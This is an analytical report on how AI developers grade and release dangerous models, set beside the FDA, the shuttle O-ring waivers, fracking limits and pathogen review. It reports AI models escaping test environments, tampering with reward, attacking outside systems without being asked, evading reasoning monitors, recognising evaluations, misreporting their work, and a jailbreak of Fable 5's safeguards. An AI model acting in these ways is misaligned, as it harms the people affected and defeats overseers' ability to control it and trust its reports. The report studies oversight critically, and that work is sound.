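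The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare but important statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a harmful goal in 1 in 1,000 of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be about 15 attempts in every million, too few to show up in an average score. Training is so extensive that even this might teach a model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood's reviewer tentatively put the chance that the models had learned to suppress such statements at 3 per cent. Outsiders can't easily estimate this chance more precisely, because the amount of reinforcement learning is a commercial secret.

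There appears to be no documented case of a developer knowingly breaking its own rule by grading a model's reasoning. The Opus 4 incident comes closest, but Anthropic seems to have been unclear about its rule at the time.

### Anthropic's halts on training environments

Anthropic has gone further than this single rule and screens its training environments, each of which combines a task, a setting and a way of scoring the result. In an experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The training used an unusually high concentration of flawed environments,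 but the experiment suggests that what an environment rewards can make a model more dangerous.

Anthropic has halted work on its training environments twice. By spring 2026 it was creating them faster than it could check them, and had found that some were exposing the models' reasoning. In April it imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments in use and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as opportunities to cheat, broken tasks and faulty settings. Anthropic allowed flagged environments back into training only after its staff had fixed them, a form of conditional permission.

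The second halt followed the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. The company paused higher-risk environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape an environment. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed with the classifier in place. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until an improved classifier was ready. Anthropic did not say how many were in each group. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the pause from the company's own announcement, so it is not independent confirmation.

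Anthropic found that reviewers screening its training environments had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. In effect, the reviewers had regraded the environments without fixing them, a weakness that also affects model grades. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

No developer appears to publish a graded list of its training techniques or environments that shows which ones it approved, refused or allowed on conditions. Anthropic presumably keeps some record of this kind internally, since it requires every repaired environment to be certified again before use. It has disclosed only that it flagged more than 10 per cent of its environments, so outsiders can't tell how many of those it later readmitted.

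## Are models graded as dangerous still released?

Developers publish much more about their models' grades than about their training environments' grades. Since July 2025, OpenAI is not known to have publicly graded a model High or Critical and then refused to release it. It did withhold one flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved in tests, but no public report gives that model's capability grade.

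### The public record

The table sorts the main cases from July 2025 to late 2026 by outcome (refusal, conditional permission, regrading, and waiver or rule change).

| Model | Grade | What the framework required | What the developer did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High (biology and chemistry) | High safeguards before release | Released it with those safeguards | Conditional permission |
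| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High (cyber) | High safeguards before release | Released it | Conditional permission, though disputed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Below CB-2; no cyber tier exists | Nothing specific to cyber | Released Fable 5 generally and Mythos 5 to trusted partners; suspended both on 12 June; restored access by 1 July | Release with safeguards, interrupted by a government order |
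| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, July 2026 | High (cyber, biology and chemistry) | High safeguards before release | Gave trusted partners a preview, then released them on 9 July | Conditional permission |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical (cyber) | Safeguards during development and before release | Paused some work, then released it with the strongest cyber functions restricted | Conditional permission |
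| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | High (cyber, biology and chemistry) | High safeguards before release | Released them with the GPT-5.6 safeguards | Conditional permission |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | CB-1 (known weapons) | ASL-3 protections or better | Released it | Conditional permission, if Anthropic kept the protections |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None published | Unknown | Shelved the release | Refusal |
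| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | Critical (cyber) | As for GPT-6 Astra | Released it to paying users and developers | Conditional permission |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Critical (cyber) | As for GPT-6 Astra | Released it to vetted customers | Conditional permission |

Permission with conditions is by far the most common outcome for flagged models and techniques. The table has no clear case of a grade being changed and no admitted case of a rule being waived, although a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex disputes whether OpenAI followed its own rules.

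By the summer of 2026, OpenAI routinely graded its models High for cyber risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the same High grades to the flagship and the two cheaper models in the family. As far as the public record shows, the High grades did not delay the launch. OpenAI began with a limited preview but attributed this to a request from the US government.

### Why did Anthropic suspend Fable 5 for 18 days?

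Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic cut off access to both on the evening of 12 June. A script run by Willison (2026), a programmer and AI writer, recorded that Fable 5 stopped answering at 9:59 pm Eastern time.

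Neither model had crossed a new threshold. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), US export controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the order came from the Department of Commerce.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive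 work, which its filters had blocked as a precaution.

This is an argument from marginal risk, and it is fairly strong if the tests were sound. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in getting the model back on sale. It also objected to the standard behind the order, arguing in a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* that recalling models over a narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

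Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after the cut-off.

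Anthropic's framework had no rule for this situation. The company described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, but the policy it put into effect on 8 July still had no cyber threshold. The industry also had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much capability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

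### How did GPT-6 Astra reach Critical?

On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it wanted models like Astra to be "deployed responsibly and broadly".

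Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra training runs and evaluations were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. The monitors alert staff when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

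OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated on 1 September that Astra had met the Critical threshold. The evidence came from benchmarks, supervised attacks by OpenAI's own experts, and an outside laboratory.

ExploitBench, the best-known benchmark, provided the weakest evidence. It tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then exploited a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws during the test.

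The expert tests were closer to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's staff gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no ideas about where to look. After 29 hours it had found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

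Irregular, the outside laboratory, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Seven is a small sample. If the challenges were independent, a model with a one-in-three chance at each would fail all seven about 6 per cent of the time. Irregular's tests also had no access to the public internet, while OpenAI's expert tests did.

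OpenAI graded its model Critical, which brought stricter duties, although it could have used these results to defend a High grade. The Critical threshold refers vaguely to "many" hardened systems, and the published expert tests describe success against one browser and one operating system.

Astra reached Critical only in cyber. It scored below all four of OpenAI's provisional cut-offs for Critical in biology, although the company says these were difficult to set. It did not reach High in AI self-improvement.

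### What did OpenAI have to do before release?

OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI never announced a complete halt. It stopped work that did not meet its new controls, continued smaller runs under stricter controls, and restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, four days before it declared the model Critical.

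Whether this satisfied the rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied only from the formal designation on 1 September, the new controls were already in place. If it applied from 7 August, OpenAI needed to have specified adequate safeguards before continuing even the smaller runs. OpenAI described its security measures publicly that day but gave no test for whether they were good enough for a Critical model.

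OpenAI announced Astra's final grade of Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement, so outsiders had no chance to examine the safeguards between the two. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI would not give Axios a launch date. The rollout began two days later.

### Were Astra's safeguards good enough?

OpenAI says its safeguards have to prevent two things: malicious users employing Astra for serious attacks, and Astra launching harmful attacks nobody asked for.

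The first safeguard against malicious users is the model's own training. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters then examine conversations and can block a response, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help. These extra layers matter because a persistent attacker can keep trying until the model fails to refuse.

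OpenAI also limits who can use the strongest cyber functions. It first opened advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, a scheme for verified defenders. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write code demonstrating an exploit, compared with 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue users got full answers to only 3.5 per cent of a separate set of broader cyber requests.

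Four private organisations tested the safeguards before launch and found no bypass that was serious by OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new techniques that got the model to help with exploits, and the company says it added protections against them. This is reasonable evidence that misuse would take effort, but it doesn't establish how much effort a well-funded attacker would need or how much harm would follow if one got through.

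The evidence about Astra's own behaviour is weaker. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test that gave models very hard security tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. But six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

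The UK government's AI Security Institute later got a less favourable result when it ran a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, The Next Web reported in September. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters might have stopped some of these attacks in the released product, but the result still contradicts any general claim that Astra stays within its limits better than its predecessor.

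Astra may also recognise some tests. When OpenAI simulated Astra's use on internal coding work, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83 per cent of tasks, against 2.56 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a forum post, rejects broad claims about a model's alignment based on measurements from everyday tasks. The objection is persuasive here because the danger at Critical comes from rare and extreme actions, which everyday tasks give few opportunities to take.

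OpenAI's safeguards include reading Astra's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. In one test, models had to follow an instruction about their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. On reasoning of similar length, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to hide sabotage, it sometimes escaped detection by OpenAI's internal monitors.

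Transformer, a publication about AI policy, went somewhat beyond the evidence when it concluded that researchers "can't understand or confidently control" the model. Most of the evasion occurred when testers asked for it, and Astra could not carry out complex mathematical tasks without its monitors detecting them. Still, OpenAI was relying on this kind of monitoring to contain its first Critical model while reporting that the model could sometimes evade it.

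Monitoring of customers' use also has gaps. It does not cover one developer interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On another, it can raise an alert for some requests but cannot stop the conversation automatically. The monitor runs alongside the model instead of approving each action in advance, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes.

The published evidence supports conditional release more strongly on misuse than on unauthorised behaviour by the model. OpenAI had made misuse harder, and outsiders had tested its safeguards. For unauthorised behaviour, it had encouraging test results and a monitor with known weaknesses, but it had not stated the level of risk at which it would have refused to release the model.

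### What happened to Critical after Astra?

In October OpenAI gave the same grade to GPT-6.1 Terra, a model built for cheap, high-volume work on computers. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI released it to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and to outside developers, with the protections it had built for Astra. OpenAI's example of a suitable task was copying invoice details into accounting software.

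The previous Terra model was graded only High and cost twice as much. OpenAI says the new one matches Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token (a small chunk of text). Within about two months, OpenAI had given one of its cheaper products a grade it first used in September.

A lower price can increase the risk even when the model and its safeguards are unchanged, but a capability grade does not reflect price. Suppose each attempt to get dangerous help has a 1 in 100 chance of success, and an attacker can afford ten attempts. The chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent. At a tenth of the price, the attacker could make 100 attempts, and the chance would rise to 63 per cent. Account bans should reduce that figure.

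On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model for finding and exploiting security flaws. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reports that OpenAI graded it Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. At first, only selected customers of Daybreak Red, a tier for authorised attack testing, could use the model, but OpenAI planned to admit all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks.

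Terra and Cyber have the same grade, but OpenAI manages their risks in nearly opposite ways. Almost anyone who pays can use Terra, but OpenAI mostly blocks its dangerous functions. Cyber's customers can use such functions, but OpenAI vets the customers first. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks in one test of remote attacks, while Astra refused all of them even with Daybreak Blue access.

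Cyber's safety therefore depends heavily on whether it obeys its authorised user. OpenAI reports that Cyber left out-of-scope services alone in 99.93 per cent of tests, up from 94.49 per cent for its predecessor. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that OpenAI monitors the model continuously and, for high-risk tools, accepts connections only from approved network addresses. These precautions are sensible but do little if a vetted customer is malicious.

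Cyber scored higher than Astra on a test of breaking into websites (40.3 against 32 per cent), but both models are graded Critical, OpenAI's top tier. If a later model is far more dangerous than either, the grade will not distinguish it from them unless OpenAI adds a tier or publishes a finer measure.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the model did not accurately report what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

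Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and telling users about its work. It had improved in other ways and was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that these gains were not enough. Most of these details come from one Wall Street Journal article that the other outlets relied on.

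OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra was credible because the company had commercial reasons to release it. Its annual developer conference was about to begin, and Anthropic released a competing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the day the news appeared. But the refusal applied to only one version. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI intended to keep the base model and train it further for future releases.

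OpenAI did not cite a capability tier as its reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but the tier may have mattered indirectly. When OpenAI released the first Astra, it said that models this capable in cyber needed a very high standard of alignment. GPT-6.1 Astra was the next version and may well have been Critical too. If so, its poor behaviour meant that it failed a condition of release, and the framework worked as intended. But OpenAI has not said this, and it might equally have withheld a less capable model that misreported its own work.

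### Have the top grades become conditions of sale?

In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. Nine months later, OpenAI released a model at that level. A reader who had relied on Axios' description could easily conclude that OpenAI had replaced a ban on release with a list of requirements for selling the model.

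OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, let the company release a model only if it scored Medium or below after safeguards, and barred further development of any model that still scored Critical. The April 2025 version, which was in force when Axios described the tier, dropped these limits. Under it, OpenAI can release a High or Critical model once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Outsiders can't tell whether Astra would have passed the 2023 test, because OpenAI no longer grades models after safeguards.

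So by April 2025, well before Astra existed as a product, the top grades had come to set conditions for selling a model. This need not be a defect, because Astra can help defenders repair software, and a version that refuses most dangerous requests may do more good than harm. The conditions also led OpenAI to delay work, pay for extra monitoring and accept that some legitimate tasks would stop unexpectedly. A flat ban on Critical models would have prevented the Firefox and Linux repairs as well as any attacks.

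But a condition protects the public only if a model can fail it. OpenAI has published no minimum refusal rate for a Critical model and no maximum rate of unauthorised actions, so it is hard to say what result would have kept Astra off the market. In 2025 the company expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but in August 2026, with Astra already in testing, it was still promising to revise it. OpenAI therefore decided what was sufficient when it already had a model to release, which setting a rule in advance is supposed to prevent.

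A sceptic would say Terra's quick release shows that OpenAI had stopped treating Critical as exceptional. OpenAI could reply that most of the effort went into building the protections, and that applying them to a second model should be much faster. That is plausible if the protections work equally well on Terra. Some of them need adjusting for each model. For example, the filters that read a model's internal activity have to be trained separately every time.

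OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that it will sometimes hold back a finished model. OpenAI has released three models with the highest cyber grade, while Astra, the only model it is known to have held back, had failed on honesty and obedience. This suggests that such failures are now more likely to stop a release than a high capability grade is. A model's capability grade is now a better guide to which safeguards OpenAI will add than to whether it will release the model.

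### Why can't anyone calculate an approval rate?

The table contains ten OpenAI models graded High or Critical, and the company released all ten. Developers usually publish a grade in the system card that accompanies a launch, so a model that a developer grades and then abandons will normally have no published grade. The ten releases therefore don't establish that OpenAI approves every model it grades High or Critical.

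Refusals to release a model become public mainly when people were expecting it. If OpenAI had also quietly withheld five High models, its release rate for High models would be 10 out of 15, or 67 per cent. With ten hidden refusals it would be 50 per cent. Nothing in the public record makes either figure, or the 100 per cent that assumes no hidden refusals, more likely than the others. GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare case where outsiders could have seen a refusal, because OpenAI announced its preliminary grade almost four weeks before launch.

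Developers also decide which models enter the count. If a company grades a borderline model just below High, that model is left out. A more cautious company that grades a similar model High and then releases it could appear to approve more dangerous models. It is also unclear what counts as one model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could count as one or two, and a developer may test many versions before choosing one to release.

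Sorting the releases by outcome is no easier. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarises an internal report, and its advisory group and leadership relied on the full version when they approved the launch. OpenAI has good reason to keep parts of the report secret, since some details could help attackers. But if a required safeguard had been missing, outsiders might have no way to find out, and they would record the release as conditional permission when it was really a waiver.

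## How often are flagged items approved in other fields?

Other fields approve flagged items anywhere from rarely to always. When advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted against a new drug, the agency approved it within a year about one time in eight. NASA flew the space shuttle seven times under a formal warning about its boosters, and the crew died on the seventh flight. American health officials approved two of the four pathogen projects sent for special review. England's regulator enforced its limit on fracking tremors until the government halted fracking.

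These figures can't substitute for an approval rate in AI, because the warnings mean different things. But each field has records of both the warnings and the decisions that followed, so readers can see which rules were upheld when somebody wanted to go ahead.

### Drugs that the FDA's advisers voted against

Before deciding on a new drug, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts and patient and industry representatives. The committee usually meets in public and votes, but the FDA makes the decision. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers every advisory committee meeting on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. Committees voted on new drugs 219 times, and 66 of those votes were against approval.

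The FDA approved eight of the 66 drugs (12 per cent) within a year. By November 2022, it had approved 26 (39 per cent): six after the committee met again and voted in favour, and 20 of the other 60.

In most of these approvals, the FDA probably didn't simply overrule its advisers. The median time to approval was 700 days after a negative vote, long enough for a company to run another trial, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. But the FDA rarely took the new evidence back to the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the advisers would have changed their minds. The FDA clearly went against its advisers on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, approving both before the arrival of trial results that the advisers had voted to wait for.

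An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008-2015*, found that when the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA tended to be less willing to approve new products. Its result differs from Daval's largely because it stopped following the drugs after a year. At that point in Daval's data, the FDA had held back 22 drugs that its advisers supported and approved only eight that they opposed. By November 2022, it was holding back five supported drugs and had approved 20 opposed ones. An approval rate for flagged items is therefore of little use unless it specifies how long the items were followed.

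The best-known dispute concerned Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's treatment that the FDA approved in 2021. According to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee Meetings* (2022), ten of the eleven advisory committee members had voted against it, and several resigned in protest.

The FDA also consulted its advisers less often, with meetings falling from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication reports that the share of new drugs that went to a committee fell from 55 per cent in 2010 to 6 per cent in 2021. Daval and colleagues suggest innocent explanations, including the cost of meetings and disruption from the pandemic. The FDA's steady agreement with its advisers therefore applies to a shrinking part of its work. In Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings*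 (2025), a researcher who has studied the committees says the FDA had begun convening ad hoc panels with apparent intellectual conflicts of interest.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. First, a vote against a drug can mean only that the company hasn't yet shown that it works, and another trial may show that it does. A High grade describes what a model can do, and more evidence rarely changes that. Second, the FDA doesn't sell the drugs it judges, while AI developers decide whether to release their own models.

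### The shuttle's launch constraint

Each joint between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber O-rings to hold in the hot gas, with the second ring as a backup. In December 1982 NASA accepted that the backup might not work once pressure rose, and classed the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a working backup, so the shuttle needed a waiver to keep flying. A senior official signed one in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. He denied that the waiver was connected to that launch, but other officials told investigators that NASA had approved it so that the shuttle could fly.

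In June 1985 engineers took apart a booster joint from a flight two months earlier and found that the main ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum of 0.090, and had damaged the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, imposed a launch constraint, a formal notice that the problem blocked further flights. He then waived it for every flight, including Challenger's last in January 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, counted six consecutive waivers before that flight.

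A 1980 letter from Marshall defined the constraint as blocking launch until engineers had solved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the flight. Mulloy described a weaker test to the Rogers Commission, which was whether the latest damage was within NASA's previous experience and whether the earlier analysis still held. Under this test, accepting damage once gave NASA a reason to accept similar damage again. NASA found eroded rings in the same type of joint after four of the six flights, although it recorded no further damage to a backup ring.

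One of the precautions made the erosion more common. After assembling a joint, technicians pressurised it to check for leaks. At low pressure, the putty that shielded the rings could hide a ring that wasn't sealing, so NASA raised the pressure. But this blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could then reach the rings in concentrated jets. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage or leakage rose from 12 per cent at the original pressure to 56 per cent after the first increase and 88 per cent after the second. NASA and the contractor, Morton Thiokol, knew that the higher pressure could have this effect.

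Mulloy had applied the constraint only to the nozzle joint at the bottom of the booster, but the joint that failed and destroyed Challenger was a field joint, which connects two segments. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had warned in July 1985 that the same kind of failure in a field joint could kill the crew.

The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), but their managers reversed the advice. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The senior officials who approved the launch didn't know about the engineers' objections, the constraint or its waivers. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

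The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, each time managers found unexpected damage, they analysed it, found a technical reason to accept it and came to expect it on later flights, so they didn't knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. She called this the normalisation of deviance. Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, objected that she had used culture to explain what was an exercise of power, since managers had overruled engineers who saw the danger.

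The evidence supports both Vaughan and Perrow, but for different periods. Vaughan explains the years before the accident well. In February 1985, for example, Thiokol concluded that the damage was "not desirable but is acceptable". Perrow's objection fits the final evening better, because the engineers did not see the risk as normal and were overruled when they objected.

AI developers can drift in the same way, as Anthropic's reviewers did when they dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms. But NASA recovered its boosters after nearly every flight and could measure how close it had come to disaster. An AI developer may never learn that its model helped an attacker, so it has less evidence to correct a bad habit. However, the developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers after release, whereas NASA could do nothing about a joint after ignition.

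### A red light at magnitude 0.5

Fracking, which involves pumping fluid underground at high pressure to crack rock and release gas, can cause small earthquakes. After tremors at Preese Hall in Lancashire, the UK government introduced a traffic-light system in 2012, according to the Royal Geographical Society. If a tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more occurred, the grade was red, and the operator had to stop pumping for at least 18 hours, reduce the pressure in the well and monitor the ground. The Oil and Gas Authority's *Hydraulic fracturing at Preston New Road update* reports that the company Cuadrilla made one such stop at its Lancashire site in December 2018, after a tremor of magnitude 0.9.

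The limit was very low. The British Geological Survey's *Seismic Activity at Preston New Road* explains that people don't usually feel tremors below magnitude 2. The Survey counted around 50 tremors near the site during the 2018 operations, the largest of magnitude 1.5. In early 2019 Cuadrilla and another shale company, Ineos, publicly pressed the government to raise the limit. Natascha Engel, the government's shale gas commissioner, resigned in April and argued that the rule amounted to a ban. The companies had a reasonable case, since the rule was stopping work over tremors that harmed nobody, but the government kept the limit.

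That August, Cuadrilla began fracking a second well. On 21 August, a tremor of magnitude 1.55 broke the site's record. The company told Power Technology (2019), in *Cuadrilla pauses fracking at Lancashire site after earth tremor*, that most local people would not have felt it. People did feel a tremor of 2.9 five days later. Each whole step in magnitude is a tenfold increase in ground motion, so this tremor moved the ground about 250 times as much as one at the red limit.

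The regulator suspended fracking at the site, and by the end of September Cuadrilla had decided to remove its equipment. In November the government imposed a moratorium across England. According to JPT's *Britain Imposes Moratorium on Hydraulic Fracturing* (2019), the regulator had concluded that current technology could not predict the tremors.

The limit stayed in place despite the companies' campaign, but it didn't prevent a much larger tremor. Rock can keep moving after the pumps stop, and the magnitude 1.55 tremor came after Cuadrilla had finished fracking for the day. An automatic stop gives full protection only if the danger ends when the activity does, so it would do little about an AI model whose weights were already public.

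The UK government also had little to lose by being strict. When it announced the moratorium in *Government ends support for fracking*, it said the country's energy supply would not be affected. When gas became scarce and expensive in 2022, Liz Truss's government lifted the moratorium, and Rishi Sunak's restored it the following month. An AI developer that withholds its main model loses revenue immediately, so it is always under similar pressure to relax its restrictions.

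AI evaluators also have no instrument as reliable as a seismometer. The British Geological Survey and Liverpool University had their own instruments around the site, so the company couldn't lower a reading by testing less thoroughly. A model's score, by contrast, depends partly on how hard the tester tries to bring out its abilities.

### Pathogen projects sent for special review

In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a special review for research that could make a potential pandemic pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. An HHS agency that wants to fund such a project must first refer the proposal to a group of officials from several disciplines. The group weighs the risks against the benefits and advises the agency, which decides whether to fund it.

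Of the four projects that agencies had referred by July 2025, two received conditional permission and none went ahead exactly as proposed. HHS reports that two bird flu studies, referred in 2018, received funding after the reviewers recommended changes. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which funds most of this research, refused to fund the risky part of a project referred in 2019 and any part of one referred in 2024.

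Even this small count of favourable verdicts depends on which version of the HHS list is used. The older version has three and the newer one has two, because they describe the review of the 2019 project differently. In the older version, HHS reported that the reviewers had found some of the project's risky part acceptable with extra safeguards, and that the funding agency had chosen safer methods instead. HHS now reports that the reviewers found the risky part unacceptable as proposed. Both versions could be true, since work that is unacceptable as proposed may be acceptable with changes.

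The larger uncertainty is about projects that never reached the reviewers. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that the group can review only the projects that agencies refer to it. Agencies must refer work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but HHS had set no standard for what that phrase means. One expert told the GAO that some people could take it to mean more likely than not, and others could take it to mean certain.

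Researchers can also remove the risky part of a proposal to avoid review. The Congressional Research Service (2022) found no public data on how many projects agencies had referred and then withdrawn. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the National Institutes of Health supported 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year involving the dangerous pathogens and toxins covered by separate rules. Most of these probably didn't meet the definition for special review, but outsiders can't check how many did. The public record of AI grades also leaves out abandoned models.

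HHS has also kept the reviewers' identities secret, partly because staff had received threats. The GAO could not determine whether the group had the expertise it needed.

Political pressure eventually made these rules stricter. In June 2025, after a presidential order, the National Institutes of Health suspended funding for this kind of work, which officials call dangerous gain-of-function research. A government-wide policy of July 2026 then replaced the special review with a ban on federal funding. But Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that potentially dangerous projects can still qualify for funding after further checks, including one by an independent body. Someone must still decide which projects the ban covers, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026)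 reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules less clear.

The government has power here because it funds the research, and the GAO found that it had only limited oversight of privately funded work. The leading AI developers fund their own training runs, so a similar rule would need another means of enforcement. Pathogen research does have better timing than AI, because reviewers see an experiment before it begins, while an AI developer usually grades a model after it has paid to train it.

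### Which schemes held, and why?

| Scheme | Who decides | What triggers action | Record of exceptions | Automatic stop? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
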